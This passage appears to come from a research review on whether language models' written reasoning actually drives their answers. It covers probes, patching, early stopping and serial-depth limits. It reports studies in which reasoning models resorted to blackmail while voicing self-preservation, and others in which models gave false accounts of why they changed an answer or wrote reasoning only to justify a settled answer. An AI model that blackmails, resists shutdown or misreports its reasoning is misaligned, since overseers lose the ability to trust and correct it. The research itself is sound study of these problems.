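A smoothly rising average can hide sudden jumps in individual traces. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of a trace and found that confidence usually jumped at one point. In traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. After that sentence, the answer hardly changed, even though the models often kept questioning and rechecking it.

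The boundary came after 13–23% of the trace for Google's Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. To test it, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left everything before it intact, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. The comparison is a little uneven because only the second group of traces still contained an unaltered derivation.

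They also left out questions that the models answered correctly with no trace, and traces that raised confidence only slightly. Their percentages therefore describe only traces that made a difference, and don't measure how often a model could have skipped the trace.

### Corrupting single steps and the "reasoning horizon"

A corrupted step can weaken a model's confidence without changing its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this through the scores that the network gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

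margin = (score of the correct answer − score of the best wrong answer) / S

loss = 100 × (margin with the clean trace − margin with the corrupted trace) / |margin with the clean trace|

S is the typical spread of a model's scores, which makes different models comparable. A loss of 100 means the corruption eliminated the margin, and a negative loss means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

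The corruptions were small, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". After each one, the researchers deleted the rest of the trace. They tested three non-reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the average loss was about 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma.

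Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already computed the answers to the puzzles and that the written steps distracted it. They add that rigid step-by-step thinking may be counterproductive for some architectures, which is close to the argument against scaffolds. But Gemma answered 99% of these puzzles correctly with its trace intact, so although the steps may have reduced its margin, they caused almost no wrong answers.

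They also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the trace, after which further steps have little or even a negative effect. They define the horizon as the step whose corruption causes the largest average loss. Individual results range more widely, from step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek-Coder on GSM8K to step 16 of 16 for two models on PrOntoQA, which leaves no steps beyond the horizon.

The design also makes late steps look unimportant, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. When the corrupted step is near the end, nearly all of the correct reasoning comes before it, so the model may already have enough to answer. The horizon is therefore a poor measure of how much of a trace is redundant. It also varies between models, and the boundaries in Gemma 4 come much earlier.

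### Why an unchanged answer does not prove the text idle

Suppose a researcher changes the 36 in Mia's trace to 38, and the model still answers 30. The model may never have used the 36, but there are at least two other explanations.

The model may have recomputed the missing step. The question still contains the 3 and the 12, so it can multiply them again when the 38 doesn't fit. In the original run, it may have read the 36 from the text instead.

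Or the model may have had two sufficient routes all along. One takes the 36 from the text and subtracts 6. The other works out the whole sum from the question inside the network. Either is enough:

| Written 36 | Internal calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 30 |
| Corrupted | Intact | 30 |
| Intact | Blocked | 30 |
| Corrupted | Blocked | Wrong |

The model gets the answer wrong when both routes fail, but a researcher who disturbs only one route at a time sees no change in either test and could conclude that neither matters.

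Recomputation complicates the results of Jia and Mu (2026) in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The difficulty of the problem mattered far more than the kind of error. Changed numbers led the model to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic problems, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K.

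Human checkers confirmed the order of the three sets but found a smaller gap. In a random sample, they put the rate for BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels.

Jia and Mu call the reasoning on easy tasks decorative. They argue that a model made to continue from the error can't solve the problem afresh, as it could if they asked for the answer in a separate turn. But the input still includes the original question, so a model that can do grade-school arithmetic can redo the step. The low rate on GSM8K shows that the model didn't need the original step, but it doesn't show that the model hadn't used it.

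They also tested a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which followed errors in only 3–17% of cases. However, they placed the errors in the worked solution the model writes after its trace, so the result provides little evidence about the trace itself.

Letting a model keep writing can greatly improve its accuracy. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models the first fifth of a weaker model's trace on GPQA questions that the weaker model would have answered incorrectly at that point. The stronger models were right in 21–34% of cases when they had to answer immediately and in 43–68% when they could continue reasoning. A test that allows further writing therefore measures a model's ability to recover as well as its dependence on the text it received.

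Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, address part of the problem of two routes by testing each step twice. They alter the numbers in a step slightly and measure how much the probability of the original answer changes, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the earlier steps altered too:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

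The first term measures whether the step is necessary, and the second measures whether it can lead the model to the answer without reliable support from other steps. If Mia's trace contained the line "check: three twelves are 36", altering only that line might not change the answer, because the first 36 would still be there. If the first 36 were altered, the intact check could still lead the model to 30, and the second term would show that influence.

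Many steps had almost no effect even by this fairer test. On MATH competition problems, about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those from the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Another model kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps from its traces.

That is good evidence that traces contain redundant text. It doesn't show that the model could have dropped the whole trace, since deleting the high-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. The test also leaves the question unchanged, so a low-scoring step could still have been one of two routes to the answer, with the other running directly from the question through the model's activations.

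### Steps that look important

If only some steps matter, can a reader pick them out? Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance without editing any text. They let the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

importance = share reaching the answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

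In one trace for a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that look almost equally important. The first time, it proposed checking the problem setup, and the probability of reaching its final answer did not change. Later, it wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong and found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

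Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the answer by more than 10 percentage points. In Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics solutions, only 1.8% of steps met this standard with reasoning mode off, and fewer did with it on.

The readers in this experiment were language models. On a standard measure of how well a ranking picks out rare items, the best untrained model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the models reached about half of that maximum. For correct solutions, they reached only 10–20%. The success with wrong answers may be partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer.

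A step can score low on this measure and still be logically necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model has to work out each part, but it does so correctly however often it restarts. Writing down a particular part therefore doesn't change the model's chance of success, so that step has an importance of zero.

With reasoning mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues say that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But every continuation in their experiment included the rest of the written reasoning, so the result shows that the model reliably solves these problems by writing, not whether it could solve them without writing.

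Models also tend to rewrite ideas that a researcher removes from their reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where four reasoning models had resorted to blackmail. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and repeated this whenever the same idea came back. Statements about self-preservation, which a reader might take for the motive, disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them permanently had a larger effect. A test that deletes a planning sentence only once can miss its influence because the model writes it again.

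### Inserted thoughts

Researchers can also add reasoning to a trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues asked three reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. The researchers then started the model's trace with a thought that it should leave that item out, for a reason that was either extreme (the model hates humans) or plausible (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name). Afterwards, they asked the model why the item was missing.

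| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, no inserted thought | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item included, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Influence admitted, extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Influence admitted, plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers. When asked about the omission, the models mostly gave unrelated explanations, such as that they had aimed for a variety of fields. Like Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, the explanation a model gives a user afterwards can be wrong, even when the trace contains the real cause.

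The low rates of admission need careful interpretation because Hao and colleagues asked the question after all 30,000 responses with an inserted thought, including those that still contained the item and so had no omission to admit. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item in 44% of the lists with a plausible reason.

Other insertions have had much less effect. Macar and colleagues added handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, and the models' decisions barely changed. When they instead used sentences with the same meaning sampled from the model, some eliminated the blackmail. Models easily override a sentence that doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning. The list experiment may have worked so well because the inserted thought was a direct order and a subjective list has no correct answer for the model to return to.

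### When the test changes the model's behaviour

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, raise the more general objection that an intervention can change the dependence it is meant to measure. They studied gpt-oss-20b adding three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model first reaches 511 and then adds 30. The researchers changed the 511 to 611 just before the model added 30, then checked whether it wrote 641, which follows from the edit, or the original 541.

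The model followed the edit an average of 39.3% of the time across five steps of this kind. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original number about half the time. On its face, this suggests that the model often does not use its written steps.

Kang and colleagues then recorded the network's attention in ordinary runs (how strongly each position drew on the others) and imposed that pattern on runs with an altered number. For the step they examined, the model followed the edit 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% when attention could adjust. In a control that imposed patterns from other runs with altered numbers, it followed the edit 14.7% of the time. The model evidently draws on the written number in an ordinary run and relies on it less when the number looks wrong.

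The effect of editing different layers supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the activations for the number in the middle layers, the model mostly followed the edit. When they replaced them in the earliest layers, it mostly returned to the original sum, perhaps because the later layers could still compensate.

This weakens any argument that a trace is redundant because the model gives the same answer after an edit. The edit itself may have made the model stop relying on the trace. It is unclear how far the problem extends, because three-digit addition is easy enough for a model to have a backup method. Kang and colleagues expect similar effects in harder problems, since each step is usually easy. Their figure of 73.3% is also an imperfect measure of how much the model normally depends on the trace, because a fixed attention pattern also prevents the model from checking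 its work.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) conclude in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that text edits can also overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts to look up, and changed one intermediate result either in the text or only in the activations at that point. The text edit produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases, and the activation change did so in 76.9%. They suggest this is possibly because the model rereads the edited transcript and adapts to it. But part of the gap may come from their method of replacing activations. When they used it on the underlying fact in the prompt, which should have changed every answer, it changed only 83%.

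## Whether the model has its answer before it writes the reasoning

Editing a reasoning trace may change how the model treats the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the text alone and examining the model's activations as it writes. If the activations already contain the final answer before the first step, the written steps may contribute nothing to it. Whether they do depends on how the network uses that early answer, which some interpretability methods can't show.

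### Probes, patching and circuit tracing

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave models yes-or-no questions and recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. Then they averaged the activations separately for the two answers the models went on to give:

w = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no"

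For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in the direction w. The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the answer, but the network may never use it. The probe may also have found something that merely tends to accompany the answer. For example, if a model usually answered no to long questions, a probe that detected length would predict its answers quite well.

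Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In a variant called steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction such as w to the activations. A change in the answer shows that the network responds to what the researcher altered. But any large disturbance can disrupt a network, so a good experiment also includes a control disturbance of the same size.

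Circuit tracing, the method that revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, follows information along a whole route through the more readable substitute network. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, give the formula for how much one feature contributes to the next:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

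Researchers can link these contributions into a map from the prompt to a single output token, but they still have to confirm the map in the original network. Tracing also takes a lot of resources, and a long reasoning trace contains thousands of tokens.

### DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS on easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of when answers become readable in large reasoning models. The study used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that need several steps.

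At each point in a trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- A forced answer gave the model's probabilities for the four letters.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the first model seemed to be heading for, or replied that it couldn't tell.

An ordinary probe that used one token's activations at a time barely beat guessing, with 32% accuracy for R1 on MMLU-Redux. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns which earlier positions to draw on and combines their activations. It reached 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the reasoning traces for questions it had not seen in training.

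On MMLU-Redux, both the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well above chance from the start of the reasoning. The text reader reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model already has high internal confidence in an answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe had given R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% since the end of the question.

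On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together. The researchers measured this by comparing how steeply the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader rose in each twentieth of the trace. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap between the two benchmarks was much larger for R1.

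The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers told the text reader to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, which makes the answer seem to appear later in the text. They also trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond its average accuracy was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and a weaker probe could miss an answer that was already present. But the forced answers don't rely on a probe, and their accuracy also began near chance on the hard questions.

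Both models were prompted to analyse each question step by step, and some of the unnecessary text on easy questions may have been a response to that instruction. This further complicates the argument against scaffolds.

### "Wait" moments

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", but they may have merely learned to sound thoughtful. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then selected the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which for R1 were 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces.

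These confident traces contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. "Wait" therefore appears more often on questions where the model is uncertain. Confident traces still contained some, so any individual "wait" may not be genuine.

The researchers also checked whether these moments coincided with sudden changes in the probe's prediction. On MMLU-Redux, they were about twice as frequent in R1's reasoning after such a change as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also depended on the size of the change and the number of steps allowed between the two events. A "wait" is some evidence that the question was difficult for the model, but it doesn't reliably mark when the model's internal answer changed.

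### Stopping early

If the answer can be read early, a program can stop the model at that point so that it doesn't generate the remaining text. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, gives the results of stopping the model once the probe's confidence reached 95% and using the probe's prediction as the answer.

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
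|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The apparent gain for R1 on GPQA-Diamond is about one question out of 157. On MMLU-Redux, R1 lost about one in thirty of its correct answers, so two thirds of the text improved accuracy only slightly. Goodfire notes that if only accuracy matters, a model might reasonably continue even when it is confident.

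Scalena and colleagues also tried stopping the reasoning early, using a probe that classified each sentence as containing no guess, a temporary guess or the final answer. On competition mathematics, stopping at the first "final answer" signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The same probe did worse on logic puzzles, where stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

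Developers could also train models not to write the surplus text. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a reward based partly on a probe. The training is meant to remove steps written after the correct answer is already recoverable. Like early stopping, it targets the end of the trace and keeps the steps that led to the answer.

### Whether the network uses the early answer

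Cox and colleagues then tested whether the direction their probe found affected the answer. They studied five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Before any reasoning, the probe's AUC was at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on statements about sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most.

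Steering along the direction w often reversed the answer, more often than steering equally far in an unrelated direction. Some models then invented a premise to support the reversed answer, such as one that wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others wrote correct premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

These results suggest that smaller models can settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to support it. But the researchers applied the push at every generated token, including the answer, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly rather than through the early decision. They also found that w often corresponded to a general concept, such as "impossible", rather than to a particular answer.

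Written reasoning can still change an answer that a model has early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the models changed no more than 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52–78% of their answers about anachronisms, even though they hardly needed written reasoning for that task.

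Cox and colleagues tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and it behaved differently. On anachronisms, the probe's AUC was still above 0.9, but steering changed hardly any more answers than the control did, so this test found no sign that the model used the direction the probe found. They speculate that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the written tokens. Their steering method may also not work well on this model.

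Reasoning models do make some decisions early, however. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether such models would call a tool, an outside program that can carry out a task for them. A probe could predict the choice with high confidence before the model wrote out its reasoning, in some cases before the first token. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often justified the new choice in its trace. Deciding whether to use a tool is much simpler than solving a hard problem, so these results don't show that a model has the solution to such a problem equally early.

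### Patching the reasoning itself

The studies above alter a direction associated with the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, instead alter the activations at the positions of the written reasoning. They run a model once with the reasoning in its input and once without, and copy activations from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Then they measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) falls. As a control, they do the same at randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. Their CoT Mediation Index combines the two falls:

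index = max(0, fall from reasoning positions − fall from control positions) / (fall from reasoning positions + fall from control positions)

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching the control positions lowers it by 1, the index is 0.5. The researchers set the index to zero when both drops are tiny.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested eleven models, from 0.6 to about 14 billion parameters, on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Averaged over layers, the index was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small reasoning model, and 0.0065 for the general-purpose Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0014 and Qwen3-4B scored zero. The researchers conclude that size alone doesn't make a model rely on its written reasoning, but that training for reasoning may. If so, this counts against the idea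 that specialised models bypass their written reasoning.

The researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the reasoning. Attention may have copied the relevant information to other positions in an early layer, in which case patching the reasoning positions in a later layer would have no effect. The average over all layers will therefore be low for any model that reads the reasoning in only a few of them.

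The experiment also differs greatly from how a reasoning model normally works, because the supporting facts and steps came from the dataset and not from the models themselves. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the index was close to zero in nearly every case. But the only "reasoning" in those prompts was the sentence "Let's think step by step", so the models had no steps to use.

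A third test ran DialoGPT-large, an old conversational model, on 20 grade-school maths problems. The index ranged from zero on five problems to 0.87 on one, and tended to be higher when a problem needed more calculation. However, the model gave the correct answer less than 1% probability on every problem, so these scores are weak evidence about how a capable model solves such problems.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched individual features in two general-purpose models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, copying 20 features from a run with three worked examples in the prompt into a run with the problem alone. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. The patch made the correct answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B, but it had no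 reliable effect in Pythia-70M and often did harm there.

This result shows that a scaffold can change a model's internal state in a way that affects the answer. It doesn't show that the model uses its own written reasoning, because Chen and colleagues took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. The patch therefore carried over the effect of the worked examples. They interpret the result more broadly, as evidence that step-by-step prompting makes the computation of larger models more faithful. Features chosen at random often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs, which suggests that the effect is spread across many features.

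These small models are useful for developing methods, because patching every layer of a 671-billion-parameter model over a long trace would take a great deal of compute. But results from them are a poor guide to large reasoning models. The effect Chen and colleagues found in one Pythia model was absent in the other, and the steering that worked on models of up to 9 billion parameters failed on GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison between Phi-4 and its small reasoning relative used only 20 questions.

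### Detectors that compare the text with the computation

Another approach is to train a detector to recognise traces that don't match the computation. Shen and colleagues identified a small circuit for each sentence written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the sequence of circuits with a representation of the sentences. The greater the mismatch, the more likely the detector was to classify the trace as unfaithful. Its labels matched human labels in 69–78% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 53–74% for a language model that classified the traces from their text.

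In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated the activations at each layer into the words they made the model more likely to produce later, then tracked how these words changed during a reasoning trace. In faithful traces, words related to the question stayed prominent and words related to checking became more common. In unfaithful traces, words for explaining and reporting became dominant early. The paper's faithfulness detector had an average balanced accuracy across five question sets of 0.75 for a Qwen3 model and 0.74 for Llama 3.1, where guessing would give 0.5. The best alternative reached about 0.65 for each model.

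Activations evidently contain clues to faithfulness that a reader of the text misses. But a detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't establish whether a particular trace is faithful. Shen and colleagues also relied on labels from human annotators, who looked for signs such as reasoning that seems to justify a predetermined answer. A detector trained on these labels learns to reproduce the annotators' judgements, which may be wrong about the model's computation.

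### When the early answer is only a guess

Even after a probe can read an answer, later reasoning can change it, as one of R1's traces from the study by Boppana and colleagues shows. The task was to predict what a line of Python 3 code would print. R1 first leaned towards the option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

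*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) measures how often early answers are wrong. Researchers prompted two models for an answer at intervals along 684 traces and looked for points where successive answers agreed. When the answers agreed early, they were correct in 27.5% of cases, compared with 85.2% if the model finished its reasoning. When they first agreed about halfway through, they were correct in 77% of cases.

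The experiment also used two different wordings to request an answer at the same points. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both wordings should have produced the same one, but early in the trace the answers often differed. Forcing an answer can therefore create a choice the model had not yet made, so the "early answer" may be partly a product of the request.

Scalena and colleagues likewise found that gpt-oss-20b often had one or more temporary answers before its final one, with an average probability of 0.69. Traces with temporary answers were more than twice as long as those without. Different traces for the same problem tended to contain the same temporary answers, so these were probably recurring candidates that the model later rejected.

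Probes can mislead in other ways. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates a signal for the final answer from a signal for an answer the model is about to write. A probe that detects the second may suggest that the model has committed to an answer when it is only about to mention a candidate. *ChainSearch* (2026) finds that probes can predict early in a trace, well above chance, whether the final answer will be correct. But the direction that best predicts this may not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour. A probe can therefore detect signs that a problem is going well when the model has no finished solution.

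Comparing a probe with a predictor that sees only the text helps rule out some accidental correlations. In *Why2Speak*, the text alone predicted a model's decision to intervene with an AUC of 0.62. When the model had to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997. When the model reasoned first, the probe stayed close to the text-only level for most of the trace and rose to 0.976 at the end. A model that can answer immediately when it has to may therefore not have an answer at the same point when it can reason first.

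Even when a model reaches a correct and stable answer early, the text that follows may still be useful. It may catch occasional errors, and Scalena and colleagues suggest that it could also help with follow-up questions. The evidence from R1 supports the narrower claim that on easy questions much of the text rarely changes the answer.

### Why difficulty depends on the model

R1 provides the clearest evidence that the type of model doesn't determine when the answer appears. The same trained model had its answer almost at once on MMLU-Redux but built it up gradually on GPQA-Diamond. If reinforcement learning had given R1 an internal way to reach answers that made writing generally unnecessary, the answer should have appeared early on the hard questions too.

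Which questions are easy depends on the model's size. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained to imitate R1. Averaged over the trace, the best probe's accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 88% for R1. In the smallest model, the answer was barely readable at first and became clear only in the second half of the trace. A model that small probably stores fewer of the relevant facts in its parameters and has to work towards an answer that R1 can recall.

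Whether a model has its answer before it writes the reasoning depends more on how many dependent steps the question requires than on how obscure it is. A single forward pass may be enough to recall an obscure fact, but a long calculation needs written intermediate results. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that, of the problems a model eventually solved, it could answer less than 5% correctly after the first step, and that accuracy rose as it completed more steps.

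Scalena and colleagues disagree about the role of difficulty, because the position of their commitment boundary depended mainly on the model family. But they left out the questions a model could answer without a trace. Those are the easiest questions for that model, and Boppana and colleagues found most of the performative text on them. The remaining differences between families are real, but they are differences in how much text follows the answer, and may reflect how long each model tends to go on checking. Difficulty largely determines whether the model needed to write anything to reach the answer.

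## How much a model can work out without writing

A model has a fixed number of layers, and a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to run in a later layer. This limits how many dependent steps the model can complete in one forward pass. If a question requires more, the model's answer will be a guess unless it writes out intermediate results.

### A chain of look-ups

Suppose a prompt lists, in no particular order, who reports to whom in a company: Ann reports to Bo, Bo to Cy, Cy to Di, and Di to Ed. The question is who is four levels above Ann. The question contains "Ann", so one attention block can find Ann's entry and retrieve "Bo". It can't retrieve "Cy" in the same layer, because finding Bo's entry depends on the result of the first look-up. With this method, each look-up takes at least one layer, so a network with eight layers could not follow a chain of twenty look-ups.

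Writing out the intermediate steps removes the limit. If the model writes "Bo, Cy, Di, Ed", each name re-enters the network at the bottom layer, so each forward pass needs only one look-up.

A network can also shorten the chain by working on several parts at once. While one position finds Ann's manager, the positions holding the other entries can each find the next manager up. Each round doubles the number of levels a link spans, from one to two, then four, then eight, so twenty look-ups take about five rounds. This works because the prompt contains every link. It is harder with facts stored in the network's parameters, such as which river flows through a city, because nothing triggers recall of the river until the network has worked out the city.

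The longest chain of dependent operations in a computation is its serial depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adapted a measure from Google DeepMind that counts only the operations between one readable piece of text and the next. For a standard transformer, the count is roughly:

depth = layers × (4 × ⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

Width is how many numbers the network stores at each token position, length is the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because a network can add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Adding 4,096 numbers this way takes 12 rounds. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a 100-token question, has a depth of 32 × (48 + 7 + 17) = 2,304.

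| Change to the model or prompt | Serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 2,304 |
| Twice the width | 2,432 |
| 1,000 more tokens in the prompt | 2,432 |
| Twice the layers | 4,608 |

Extra width and extra text let the network do more computation in parallel, but they barely increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. Each written token adds another full pass through the network. Redwood Research restarts its count of sequential steps at each written token because people can read the token. By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown little in recent years.

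### What the theory proves

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers with a fixed number of layers, however long the question, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Without writing, such a network can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, though the layers may be very wide. Most complexity theorists believe that following arbitrarily long chains of look-ups is outside this class.

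If the number of tokens a network writes grows with the logarithm of the question's length, they add little to what it can solve. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the network can imitate any machine that reads its input once and moves between a fixed set of states, with a slight change to how the network normalises its activations. If the number can grow as any polynomial of the length, the network can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

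Li, Liu and colleagues reached a similar result under stricter assumptions in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They held the precision of each number constant and let only the width grow slowly. Their transformers can carry out any logical circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as tracking the result of many successive reorderings. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, most of all in networks with few layers.

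These theorems are about which calculations a model could perform with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. They also describe what happens as questions grow without limit, so we can't use them to work out whether a particular 100-layer model can do five look-ups or fifty. And they require the tokens only to carry information forward, not to make sense to a reader.

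### Filler tokens

A model that writes dots before its answer gets more forward passes but no new information, because each dot is the same whatever the model has calculated. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to use dots this way in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). One task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With dots, the transformers solved problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately.

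Filler helps here because the network can check each group of three separately, using different dots for different groups and combining the results at the last position. Filler would not help in the same way with the company example, where the second look-up can't start until the first is complete. Pfau and colleagues found that, even on suitable tasks, the networks learned to use dots only with detailed training aimed at that skill. This fits the 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues, in which dots did not make a chat model more accurate.

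Newer models can benefit from filler text without special preparation by the experimenter. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a 2026 OpenAI model that had to answer without a chain of thought ("CoT"). Adding the numbers 1 to 500 to the end of the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, rose by 3.7 points. But on numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler numbers lowered its score by 14.2 points. The model did not write the filler, so the gains can't come from messages hidden in it. They probably come from working on parts of the problems in parallel.

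### Measuring unwritten ability in human minutes

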